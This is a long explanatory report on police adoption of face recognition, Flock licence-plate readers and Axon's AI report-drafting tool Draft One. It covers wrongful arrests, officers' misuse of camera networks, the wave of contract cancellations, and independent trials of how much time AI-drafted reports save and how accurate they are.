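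In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on leaked Clearview data that ran up to February 2020. It listed 1,803 publicly funded bodies, most of them police agencies, whose staff had used or tried the app, running nearly 340,000 searches in total. The reporters, Mac, Haskins and colleagues, contacted all of them: 335 confirmed that employees had tried it, 210 denied it, 97 declined to comment and the rest did not reply. Officials at some agencies did not know that their officers were using the app until the reporters asked. New York's police said they had no formal relationship with Clearview, but earlier leaked records showed more than 11,000 searches from accounts linked to the department.

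A free trial needs no budget vote, so neither the police chief nor the council had to be involved. It took Hill's newspaper article to prompt New Jersey's attorney general, who ordered the state's police to stop using Clearview within a week of its publication.

Federal agencies did no better at overseeing face recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2021 that 13 of 14 federal agencies using outside face recognition systems did not know which systems their staff used. One agency told the auditors that its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. In September 2023 the GAO looked at seven law enforcement agencies and found that staff had run about 60,000 searches while their agencies required no training. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had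 completed a course in face recognition. A town with only a police chief and a part-time attorney to oversee such searches was unlikely to do better.

Unlike PredPol, face recognition had a neutral national tester, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This federal laboratory runs developers' algorithms on large sets of photographs and publishes the error rates. In 2019 it reported that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. But testing was voluntary, and Clearview did not submit its algorithm until 2021. Before then, the company had shown police a test in which a panel of three people used photographs of 834 politicians and declared the app 100% accurate.

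NIST's tests also measure only the matching, and most of the problems arise afterwards. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a blurry still from a shop's camera had brought up an old driving licence photo of his. Police put the photo in a line-up, and a security contractor picked him out, though she had seen only the video and not the theft itself. A search through millions of faces is designed to find somebody who looks like the thief, so her choice of Williams added very little evidence.

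Randal Reid of Georgia was jailed for six days in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A sheriff's office there had used Clearview, but the detective attributed the identification to a "credible source" in the warrant application. Such wording makes wrongful arrests involving face recognition hard to count. The Washington Post had documented eight by January 2025, most of them of Black people, and others have surfaced since. The true number must be higher, because an innocent person who never learns about a face-recognition search has no reason to attribute the arrest to it. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop making arrests or holding line-ups based on a match alone.

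San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of face recognition in May 2019, and about twenty others followed. Several bans did not last. New Orleans passed one in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022, when violent crime was rising. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, then replaced that rule a year later with one that allowed only algorithms scoring at least 98% on a NIST test. Relying on a national test seems sensible, though it does not prevent bad line-ups.

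Police also sometimes got around bans on face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times, and police in Austin at least 13 times. In New Orleans, the 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects and required reports to the council. The Post found in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from a network of more than 200 cameras run by a private group, Project NOLA, and that the alerts did not appear in the reports. Project NOLA was a charity, so once again the council had no purchase to consider.

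### How a town's plate readers join a network

A Flock camera photographs the back of every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate, notes details such as the make and colour, and stores the record with the time and place, typically for 30 days. It also checks each plate against lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and alerts the police if it finds a match.

Each police agency chooses who else can search its records. It can keep them to itself, share them with agencies it names, or turn on a statewide or national lookup tool. To search other agencies' cameras through the national tool, an agency has to open its own. This exchange greatly benefits a detective in a town with ten cameras, and it explains much of Flock's growth. By February 2026 the company had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

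In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas, looking for a woman who had had an abortion, had searched 83,345 cameras in 6,809 separate networks, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Officials in Washington State and Illinois had bought cameras to catch car thieves and had never decided to take part in such a search.

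Flock's audit log records each search, who made it and the reason the officer typed in. Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, requested six months of the log. Petrovich (2026) reported in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that the local police had run 5,078 searches and 459 outside agencies had run 1,597,918, or about 315 for every local search.

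A single nationwide search appears in the log of every town it covers, so the figure does not mean that officers went looking for a car in Pflugerville 1.6 million times. Pflugerville still could not hope to supervise these searches. Checking just 1% of the outside searches, at a minute each, would take one employee nearly seven working weeks.

Some towns did not know they were sharing licence-plate data. In Mountain View, California, the lookup tool was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras, and more than 250 other agencies in the state ran about 600,000 searches, according to recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026). The same document describes an Illinois state audit that found Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection use Illinois data.

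### Do plate readers work?

There is little evidence on how licence-plate readers affect crime, given how widely they are used. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots*, ran a randomised trial across 30 high-crime spots in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, and found that patrols with car-mounted readers did not reduce crime. Fixed networks such as Flock's mainly help detectives after a crime, so a council can't learn much about them from this trial. Flock claimed in a 2024 study that its technology helped to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the two academics credited with overseeing the study later told 404 Media that police records were too varied and incomplete to support that kind of analysis.

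Plate readers have had individual successes. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) includes a claim that the cameras have helped find about 10,000 missing people. It also quotes Austin's mayor, Kirk Watson, who said in May 2026 that plate readers could have helped police catch three shooting suspects sooner. Austin had ended its Flock contract the year before.

Licence-plate readers also make mistakes. Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen, according to a city audit described in The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Capital Analytics Associates' *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI* reports that an internal review in Roseville, California, found misread plates in 71% of theft alerts. A camera that reads nearly every plate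 correctly could still produce that rate, because so few passing cars are stolen that false alerts can outnumber real ones. But at that rate, an officer who draws a gun because of an alert will usually be pointing it at the wrong person. Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple and their baby at gunpoint after one such error.

### What the audit logs caught

The logs also showed that some officers used the cameras for private reasons. In Sedgwick, Kansas, a town of fewer than 2,000 people, the police chief searched for the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in about four months, giving false reasons such as a missing child. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to using police databases and Flock cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence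 grows as rules lag behind*. Similar allegations have come up in at least eight other states. The Record reports that a grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted one officer on 100 felony charges.

In August 2026 the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for warrants, began to collect such cases. Its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) counted more than 140, including wrongful stops as well as stalking. Two weeks later the list had 170, 57 of them in Georgia, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026). Georgia's high count may not mean that its police are worse than others. Flock is based in Atlanta, the area has about 5,000 of its cameras, and people there were looking hard for cases that summer.

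Flock said in May that misuse was rare and that its permanent logs helped to investigate it. The logs do help, and most police software offers less. But someone has to read them, and in Sedgwick the person with the authority to do so was himself stalking his ex-girlfriend. Nobody knows whether misuse is rare. The known cases are a tiny fraction of all searches, but an improper search looks like any other in the log if the officer types a plausible reason.

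Flock has since added tools that flag suspicious searches and a requirement to attach a case number. The American Civil Liberties Union called these "largely hollow security promises" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. That seems harsh, since an auditor can check a search against its case number, though only if the agency employs an auditor. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in October that the company would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law. Flock had not yet dropped any customer over abuse, according to *If a customer knowingly broke the law, we would fire them* (Constantin, 2026).

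### From 30 cancellations to more than 200

Immigration was the main issue in the first year of cancellations, as residents feared that local cameras were helping federal agents find people to deport. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) recounts that Flock had insisted it had no federal contracts, then admitted in August 2025 to a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. The company paused the pilot, but many councils had stopped trusting Flock. EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. By February 2026, NPR had counted at least 30 since the start of 2025, and Mountain View's council voted unanimously that month to leave Flock.

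Cancellations of Flock contracts then rose sharply. In late August TechSpot (2026) reported 214 since 2021, 165 of them in 2026. The Record, using a tally by the privacy group Secure Justice, found that more than 90 cities and counties left in August alone. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to end its contract, at about the time that a possible case of an officer tracking a domestic violence victim came to light, according to NBC 7 San Diego (2026). In December the journalist Ken Klippenstein's *Deflocked* (2026) put the total since January at nearly 300 state and local governments.

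Most of these counts come from campaigners, and they measure slightly different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and lapsed contracts, while EFF's figure includes towns that never signed. These differences don't change the basic picture that cancellations rose several-fold in 2026 and the great majority of customers stayed. Even 300 departures would be about 5% of the 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates.

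Flock replied in August that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one that year. It did not say how many new customers it had. If "non-renewals" covered all 165 of the year's cancellations, the claim would imply about 1,650 new cities in under eight months, so Flock was probably using a narrower definition. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company told staff on 2 December that it would lay off about 28% of them, after an 18% cut in October. Its founders said the past year had been their hardest, and Flock promised a new product to prevent abuse.

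The Flock cancellations are the best example in recent policing of scattered local decisions holding a vendor to account. Towns that dropped PredPol left almost no record that other towns could find. With Flock, volunteers kept public lists of cancellations and incidents, and one town's log gave residents of the next town the idea of asking for theirs. It helped that anyone could see the cameras and that the system kept a log. Even so, this happened only after thousands of communities had signed up.

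Some cities had trouble getting Flock to remove its cameras or keep them off. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes how, after Plymouth cancelled its contract, Flock would not say when it would remove the hardware, and the police chief unplugged the cameras. Eugene, Oregon, learned from a member of the public that Flock had switched a camera back on after the police had ordered it shut down. Denver, whose council had rejected an extension in 2025, gave a plate-reader contract to Axon in March 2026 (Breached.company, 2026). Alexandria has been more careful. After its police cancelled Flock in October, the council took up rules for any future surveillance technology, and the vice mayor said that the city was not just switching vendors (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*).

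Other places have kept the cameras on better terms. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, renewed after negotiating safeguards. A town can reasonably decide that catching car thieves is worth some loss of privacy for its own residents.

A town council that approves plate readers also decides for everyone who drives through, and for people in other towns whose police join the same network. If it later removes its cameras, its residents still pass those in the next town on their way to work. Only a state or the federal government can set rules that apply across towns. Florida barred plate readers from state highways in August 2026, and Texas stopped its state agencies from spending public money on Flock's readers. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Police there can still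 spot a stolen car, but a detective in another state who searches the records a week later will find almost nothing.

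## How language models reached police through existing contracts, 2024 to 2026

Axon was already the dominant American supplier of body cameras when it unveiled Draft One, which drafts police reports from the cameras' audio, in April 2024. A department with Axon cameras could start using it without a new device or supplier.

A police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially for minor crimes, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson points out in the Associated Press article *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024).

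### From camera audio to signature

An AI-drafted report goes through six steps:

1. **Recording.** The body camera records the incident, and the footage goes to Axon's online evidence system.
2. **Transcript.** Software turns the speech into text. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, officers can also use other audio and video files that the evidence system can play.
3. **Draft.** The officer picks a type of incident, such as a traffic violation, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. In Oklahoma City this took eight seconds for a search that had lasted nearly an hour.
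4. **Gaps.** Axon instructs the model to leave a bracketed gap wherever a detail seems necessary but is missing, such as a suspect's height. A sample traffic-stop report in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) has a gap for any safety advice the officer gave the driver.
5. **Edits.** The officer fills in or deletes the gaps and corrects mistakes.
6. **Signature.** The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that it matches the officer's own recollection. The officer then submits the text or pastes it into another company's records system, and the original draft disappears.

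The gaps make an officer stop at details the model marks as missing, but not at details it gets wrong, which appear in ordinary sentences. *Reporting Live*, an interview with Axon, describes an optional safeguard the company offers departments for this problem, in which the software plants obvious errors that the officer has to remove before submitting the report. That should catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but removing an obvious error is weaker evidence that an officer would notice a wrong street name. EFF also found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards against unread drafts at least three times.

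Draft One does not use the video, so a shove, a nod or a knife on a table gets into the draft only if somebody mentions it aloud. Axon tried having software describe the video but gave up, partly because some descriptions were insensitive about race and other aspects of people's identity. Axon advises officers to "narrate out loud", and Jason Bussert, an Oklahoma City police captain, expects them to become "more and more verbal".

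Narration helps the software but also gives it the officer's interpretation. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the words go into the transcript whether or not the person was resisting, though the officer might have written the same thing by hand. Video can provide a check, but only if somebody watches it. Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the COPS Office (2025), the part of the Justice Department that supports local policing, that if an officer says someone appears drunk, the video will support or undercut the claim.

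Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that Draft One worked badly in the downtown bar district because of the noise. In Oklahoma City, a draft about an encounter with someone who spoke no English left out everything that person had said. EFF asks how the software handles a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" just to show that he is listening, since a summary could turn this into agreement or even a confession.

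The microphone can also pick up things the officer missed. Sergeant Matt Gilmore of Oklahoma City praised a draft for including the colour of a getaway car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing. That detail could help to find a suspect, but Gilmore could not have checked it against his own memory, as officers are meant to do when they sign the statement.

### The officer who became a frog

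In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel said in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*.

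The department was trying two products, Draft One and the newer Code Four. FOX 13 did not report which one wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Vice's *An AI Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* later attributed the error to Draft One, while Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) named neither product. FOX 13 also watched Code Four draft a report on a staged traffic stop. That draft was fairly normal but still needed corrections.

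Whichever product it was, the camera's microphone would have picked up speech from the television along with speech from people in the room. Once the software has turned all the speech into text, a line from a film can look like a line from a witness. The language model then has to write one coherent account from the whole transcript. An officer in the room would know which voices came from the television, but the transcript may not give the model any way to tell.

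The frog was a lucky error because anyone who read the report would notice it before signing. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a man threatening to kill his wife. An officer writing up a real domestic dispute at the end of a long shift could easily miss the mistake.

### Whose model it is, and who can change it

Draft One combines a language model from OpenAI with software that Axon built around it. According to Microsoft, Axon built the product on Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Police departments therefore get OpenAI's model through two other companies, Axon and Microsoft.

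Axon's report-writing tool ran on GPT-4 Turbo at launch, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*. Axon's product manager said the company had turned down the "creativity dial" so that the model would stick to the facts, presumably meaning the setting engineers call temperature. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then picking one. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks one of the most likely words. This makes the drafts more consistent and probably less fanciful, but it doesn't make them accurate if the transcript is wrong.

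Agencies control some of Draft One's settings, including which types of incident it can be used for and whether it inserts deliberate errors into drafts. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a newer feature that learns a department's preferred style by comparing drafts with finished reports. The feature keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of a department's draft-report pairs, and deletes the pairs within six hours. An agency's administrator can turn it off.

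Axon does not appear to have published any rule giving agencies a similar say over replacing the language model. Because Draft One runs online, Axon can presumably change the model for every customer at once, and it will have to do so whenever OpenAI or Microsoft retires an old one. A department that carefully checked Draft One in 2024 may be using a different model now. Chicago's police had likewise replaced the version of their risk list that RAND evaluated.

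Departments have used the choices they do have very differently. Oklahoma City showed the tool to prosecutors, who advised caution, and then limited it to minor incidents without arrests. Lafayette, Indiana, let all its officers use it on any kind of case. Boulder began with minor incidents and extended it to everything, including a sexual assault case, after prosecutors said they were impressed with the reports. Redfearn also planned monthly checks of reports against the video. These cities differ in many ways, but probably not in whether the software is safe to use for felonies.

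### An AI tool inside the camera contract

Other companies can build similar tools. Truleo's Field Notes uses Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that provides AI models, and follows nearly the same steps as Draft One. The officer picks a type of incident, fills in the missing details and signs. For a domestic call, the software prompts the officer for details about children and injuries. Mark43 sells the records systems where departments file their finished reports, so it too can offer AI drafting to existing customers.

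Two 19-year-olds who had dropped out of MIT created Code Four. It costs about $30 per officer a month, or about $7,200 a year for a department of 20, which is low enough to avoid competitive bidding in many places.

"Everyone has access to frontier models," Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wrote to shareholders in the company's annual report (Axon, 2026). He sees Axon's advantage in "the physical sockets already on the officer", meaning the cameras, Tasers and sensors that police already wear. Axon can add AI tools to a contract that a department was already going to renew, without having to persuade it to take on another supplier, as Truleo must.

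Axon does this with a package called the AI Era Plan, which includes Draft One and live translation. It booked about $750 million of these plans in 2025, their first full year, about 10% of its $7.4 billion in total bookings. Bookings are the value of contracts signed, not money received that year, and some of Axon's contracts with state and local governments run for ten years. Spread over ten years, $750 million is $75 million a year, and over five years $150 million, both small compared with the company's 2025 revenue of $2.8 billion.

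Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports on three places that considered Axon packages and reached different decisions.

Rialto, California, where the small body-camera experiment took place, approved a nine-year contract in November 2025 for $14.3 million, or about $1.6 million a year. It covered AI-written reports, translation in more than 50 languages, surveillance cameras with AI search, and drones. "We fell behind the curve," the police chief told the council, which approved the deal unanimously. The council thus approved four technologies with very different risks in one vote, for a term that will outlast several generations of language models. A council member who liked the translation but doubted the reports would have had to single out one part of a large package.

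In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a ten-year, $45 million proposal. One of its concerns was that the deal would use up money needed to hire and keep officers. Smith had told investors that understaffed departments were shifting money from hiring to technology. He had also told them that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, a claim the union's president, Sergeant Aaron Cross, called absurd. The union was protecting its members' jobs and pay, and its opposition gave the county a reason to examine the price closely but gave nobody a particular reason to check the reports for errors.

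Kennewick, Washington, had an expiring contract for cameras and Tasers. Its police liked the equipment, and a new contract would have cost about the same with or without AI, according to assistant chief Jason Kiel. The department took the AI features but has not turned them on. It first wants to decide, for example, whether officers may use AI to draft reports on arrests or only on incidents like a reported theft.

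This is bundling at no extra charge, so a finance officer has no reason to ask whether the product is worth buying. Kennewick also shows that bundling doesn't force anyone to use the product. Its police behaved sensibly, but a less careful department could have turned on everything that same afternoon. Saying no later may also be harder than it looks, since officers who have got used to the software will not want to lose it.

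Kennewick's contract is also a reason to be cautious about Axon's sales figures, which can include tools that no officer has opened. If the price is the same with and without the AI, it isn't clear how much of the sales revenue, if any, comes from the AI.

Sales kept growing in 2026. Axon reported that software revenue from its AI Era Plan had grown by almost 700% in a year, from a low base (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many agencies bought the plan. Three of the quarter's five largest AI Era Plan deals came from outside the United States, where Axon has been adapting Draft One to other countries' reports, so the growth is weaker evidence about American police than it might seem.

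Axon's third-quarter revenue of $908.6 million was below analysts' expectations, and the company cut its forecast for the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this mainly to delays in three federal deals for counter-drone equipment. Revenue from software and services rose by 43%, so the bad quarter is not a sign that police had lost interest in AI.

### How many agencies use it?

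Nobody appears to have published a national count of police agencies that use language models, or a survey of a representative sample. The Justice Department surveyed agencies about body cameras in 2016, but no similar survey exists for AI-drafted reports.

The highest adoption figure in circulation comes from the National Policing Institute, a research organisation that works with police. Its brief *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of the agencies at a San Francisco meeting had formally deployed at least one AI tool. Microsoft hosted the meeting and helped pay for it. The participants came from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, and had accepted invitations to a one-day discussion of AI.

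The brief's 83% can't be a share of 13 agencies, because ten would be 77% and eleven would be 85%. Its other percentages, 44% with no AI training and 61% with someone in charge of AI, don't match a whole number out of 13 either. All three match whole numbers out of 18, so they probably count people, with some agencies counted more than once.

Two months earlier, the same institute had reported a much lower figure in *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026), based on a poll of 217 people at a police accreditation conference. Of these, 38% said their agency was using AI, 32% said it was testing or evaluating it, and 20% said it was not using it. This group was larger and more ordinary, but people who attend an accreditation conference still probably come from better-organised departments. "Using AI" could also mean editing a press release. Neither figure measures how many agencies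 let a language model draft reports.

Axon's figures don't show how many agencies have switched on the product. The company has contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies, but that count covers all its products and presumably includes foreign police. Within months of its launch, more than 500 agencies had switched on a different product, Axon Assistant, a voice tool on the body camera that can translate and answer questions about policy.

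Axon told Proof News that Draft One had been used for 100,000 incident reports in its first year. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida told EFF that it had produced more than 3,000 with the tool between December 2024 and March 2025. At that rate, about eleven agencies like Palm Beach could account for Axon's first-year total. Palm Beach is a big agency, and many smaller ones were certainly using the tool too, but the comparison suggests that either most agencies that had bought Draft One used it lightly at first or a few large customers produced most of the reports.

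A researcher could ask every agency which of its reports were written with Draft One, but some don't know. Palm Beach could count its reports by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one. Lafayette, which has no such requirement, told EFF that it could not produce a list. When the police in Frederick struggled with a similar request, an Axon employee exported the data and explained that the company tracked which reports used Draft One. Axon could therefore probably publish a count of agencies and reports, but in 2024 it declined to tell the Associated Press how many departments were using the product.

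### Tools that nobody sold

Even a full list of Axon's customers would miss officers who use public chatbots on their own. Police leaders at the San Francisco meeting assumed that this unsanctioned use was happening. One warned that officers were using AI, perhaps without anybody's approval, and that "it is going to be sooner or later before it bites us". The National Policing Institute adds that some officers write with AI on personal devices and that some have acted on information it gave them.

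No one knows how many officers do this, because an officer who breaks a rule is unlikely to report it. Clearview knew that its trial users were police, but the developer of a general chatbot may not know that a customer is a police officer, and the department has no log to check.

Chatbots are also likely to make different errors from Draft One, which starts from a transcript of what people said. An officer who types three lines of notes into a chatbot and asks for a full report gives the model much less information, and it may invent plausible details. Case details also end up in a private account outside the department's control. Axon has a fair argument that an approved product with secure storage and a required signature is better. A chief who forbids Draft One and does nothing else may increase chatbot use instead of reducing AI use, although nobody has measured whether this happens.

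Training would be a cheap first step. Yet even among people interested enough to attend the San Francisco meeting, 44% reported that their agency had given nobody training specific to AI.

Some agencies have begun to build their own tools. A deputy at one agency represented at the meeting took two weekends, with help from AI, to write an application that transcribes investigators' interviews. Staff now use it, and the agency expects it to cost less than $100,000 a year. A participant said they were no longer becoming reliant on products and could build things themselves in a fraction of the time. The meeting's rules kept the agency anonymous, so other sheriffs who read about the tool cannot call to ask how well it works.

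An agency that builds its own tool can see the instructions given to the model, keep every draft and choose when to change models, none of which is easy for a Draft One customer. But without a purchase there are no bids and no contract for a lawyer to read, and the person best able to test the software may be the deputy who wrote it. The institute's brief gives the building time and the cost but no error rate, though a transcript error that changes "I didn't" to "I did" can decide a case. If the deputy who wrote the tool takes a job elsewhere, the agency will have software that no vendor supports and perhaps nobody left on the staff understands.

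## What independent tests found about AI-drafted police reports

Axon launched Draft One with a testimonial from Sergeant Robert Younger of the Fort Collins police in Colorado, who said his department was spending 82% less time writing reports, according to Police Magazine. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, told Proof News he suspected the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

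By April 2025 the Fort Collins figure was 67%, according to Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025). The company also listed time savings of 61% at the Leon County Sheriff's Office in Florida, 50% in Campbell, California, 30 minutes a report for 26 officers in Boulder, and 418.53 hours over three months in Fairfax County, Virginia.

Leon County's claim is the most informative because it gives the underlying average times of 24.6 minutes for a report written manually and 9.46 minutes for one written with Draft One. But the comparison would be misleading if deputies used the tool mostly for simple incidents, which are quicker to write up anyway. Axon also chose which results to publish, and its list omits the police in Anchorage, Alaska, who by then had tried Draft One for three months and turned it down.

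Axon's largest figure for the time Draft One saves is 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes a report. The figure relies on a survey asking users whether the tool saved them time. In October 2026 the company still claimed that Draft One cuts report-writing time in half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

### A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire

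The police in Manchester, a city of about 115,000 people, wanted to test Draft One before adopting it fully. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trial. The researchers randomly picked 85 patrol officers from those willing to take part, then randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video with instructions to describe aloud what they saw and to check every draft carefully.

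The study counts as an independent evaluation because it had no outside funding and the Manchester police department, where Matthew Barter is a lieutenant, was a possible buyer rather than a seller. None of Axon's figures count as independent.

The researchers timed report writing with the department's records system, which logs when an officer opens and submits each report, instead of asking officers how long they took. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data. The trial produced 755 reports.

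The table gives the results in minutes. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data), calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports counted | Average without AI | Difference with AI | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
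| Under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The first row shows the main analysis the researchers had planned, but it is so imprecise that we can conclude almost nothing from it alone. Twenty-three reports stayed open for four hours or more, in some cases presumably because the officer went home and finished the next day, and those few reports heavily distort the results. Without them, the results are much more precise, and the officers with Draft One took very slightly longer, by an amount that could easily be chance.

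Dropping reports because they took a long time is a bit risky, since the tool might affect how many run long. Another check keeps all 755 reports but compares the logarithms of the times, so that a few enormous values can't dominate. On this measure, the officers with Draft One were about 2% faster, and the data fit anything from about 20% faster to 20% slower. That range is enough to reject a saving of 82% in Manchester, or even 50%.

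The second row of the table shows that the product could still save up to four minutes a report, or 40 minutes a week for an officer who writes ten reports. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that many departments would save money if AI saved each officer just tens of minutes a week. The trial therefore refutes the advertising, but it doesn't prove that the product is a waste of money.

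Draft One writes a draft in seconds but saved officers little time, partly because the narrative is only one piece of a police report. Officers also have to fill in separate entries for every victim, witness and suspect, and for every item of property they collect, which Draft One did not do for them. Adams and colleagues add that many officers already use templates for common incidents, so they were not writing those reports from scratch. Barter told Proof News that officers also spent time checking and correcting the drafts.

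This might explain why Manchester and Leon County got different results, since both could be right if Leon County timed only the narrative. But a chief who hears that report-writing time will fall by 61% expects officers back on patrol sooner, and that did not happen in Manchester.

### Half the officers thought they had saved time

After the trial, the researchers surveyed the same department for *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time. Officers with and without the tool did not differ significantly in how useful they thought it was or how much they believed it improved speed and quality. Their opinions may therefore come more from what they had heard about AI than from using the tool.

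In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams says it is "empirically not true" that the tool saved these officers time, and attributes their belief that it did to confirmation bias. This is slightly overstated, because the average saving could be zero even if some officers gained time and others lost it, so some of the 48% may have been right. All of them could have been right only if their colleagues lost about as much time as they gained.

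Barter's more sympathetic explanation is that editing a draft feels like saving time because it takes less thought than writing one. Officers may reasonably value the reduced effort at the end of a long shift, but it does not give them more time on patrol.

The survey undermines Axon's figure of 2.2 million minutes, which is based on the same kind of question. Small departments that judge a free trial by asking officers whether it saved time could also be misled, since about half the officers in Manchester would have said yes.

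### What 92 supervisors noticed

Manchester's supervisors told Boehme and colleagues that they saw noticeable improvements in the quality and completeness of reports. According to Adams and colleagues, an earlier double-blind study by Axon itself found that Draft One improved terminology and coherence but left completeness, neutrality and objectivity about the same.

In 2026 Adams and a research team independently tested the quality of AI-drafted reports. They recruited 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Draft One had drafted 20 of them, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes AI-drafted reports. The reviewers made 354 evaluations, an average of about 4.4 per report.

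Independent testing found no reliable difference in overall quality between AI-drafted reports and those written without AI. A computer analysis of the text found that the AI-drafted reports used longer words and were harder to read. The longer words may be what Axon's study counted as better terminology.

The reviewers rated the AI-drafted reports lower on accuracy. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile of ordinary reports to about the 36th.

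The p-value for accuracy was 0.038. If AI drafting had no effect on how accurate a report seemed, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such studies. That would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had compared only accuracy, but they made six such comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.038 or lower would be about 21%. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by six, giving 0.23, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

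That correction is probably too harsh. Ratings of the same report tend to move together, so six ratings are not six independent chances of a false positive. Accuracy was also the obvious concern beforehand for a report drafted from a noisy recording.

In the study, the AI-drafted reports did worse on all six ratings. If each rating were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). But this calculation assumes the ratings were independent, and a reviewer who disliked a report may have marked it down on everything.

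The study suggests that AI-drafted reports seem less accurate, but a larger study should check this. It is stronger evidence against the claim that Draft One improves reports, because a substantial improvement should have raised at least one of the six ratings.

These ratings also measure how accurate a report appears. A reviewer who has only the text can notice a contradiction or a suspicious gap, but cannot tell whether the report gives the wrong color for a car.

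The reviewers rated the AI-drafted reports as less complete, but approved about 22% of the reports in each group. That rate matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt, so the reviewers were not lenient. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 88 of them concerned AI-drafted reports, and the study could have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in approval by chance.

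Finally, the researchers asked the reviewers which reports involved AI. The reviewers scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The experienced police managers in this study could not tell which reports were AI-drafted and approved them at the same rate as the others. These results are hard to reconcile with the ACLU's conclusion that AI may fool other people but does not fool experienced police managers. Departments that rely on sergeants to catch what officers miss have little reason to be reassured by this study.

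### Can officers catch the mistakes themselves?

Officers are better placed than sergeants to catch mistakes because they were at the incident. In a 2025 project, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well officers find errors. The project's organiser later wrote the Federation of American Scientists memo.

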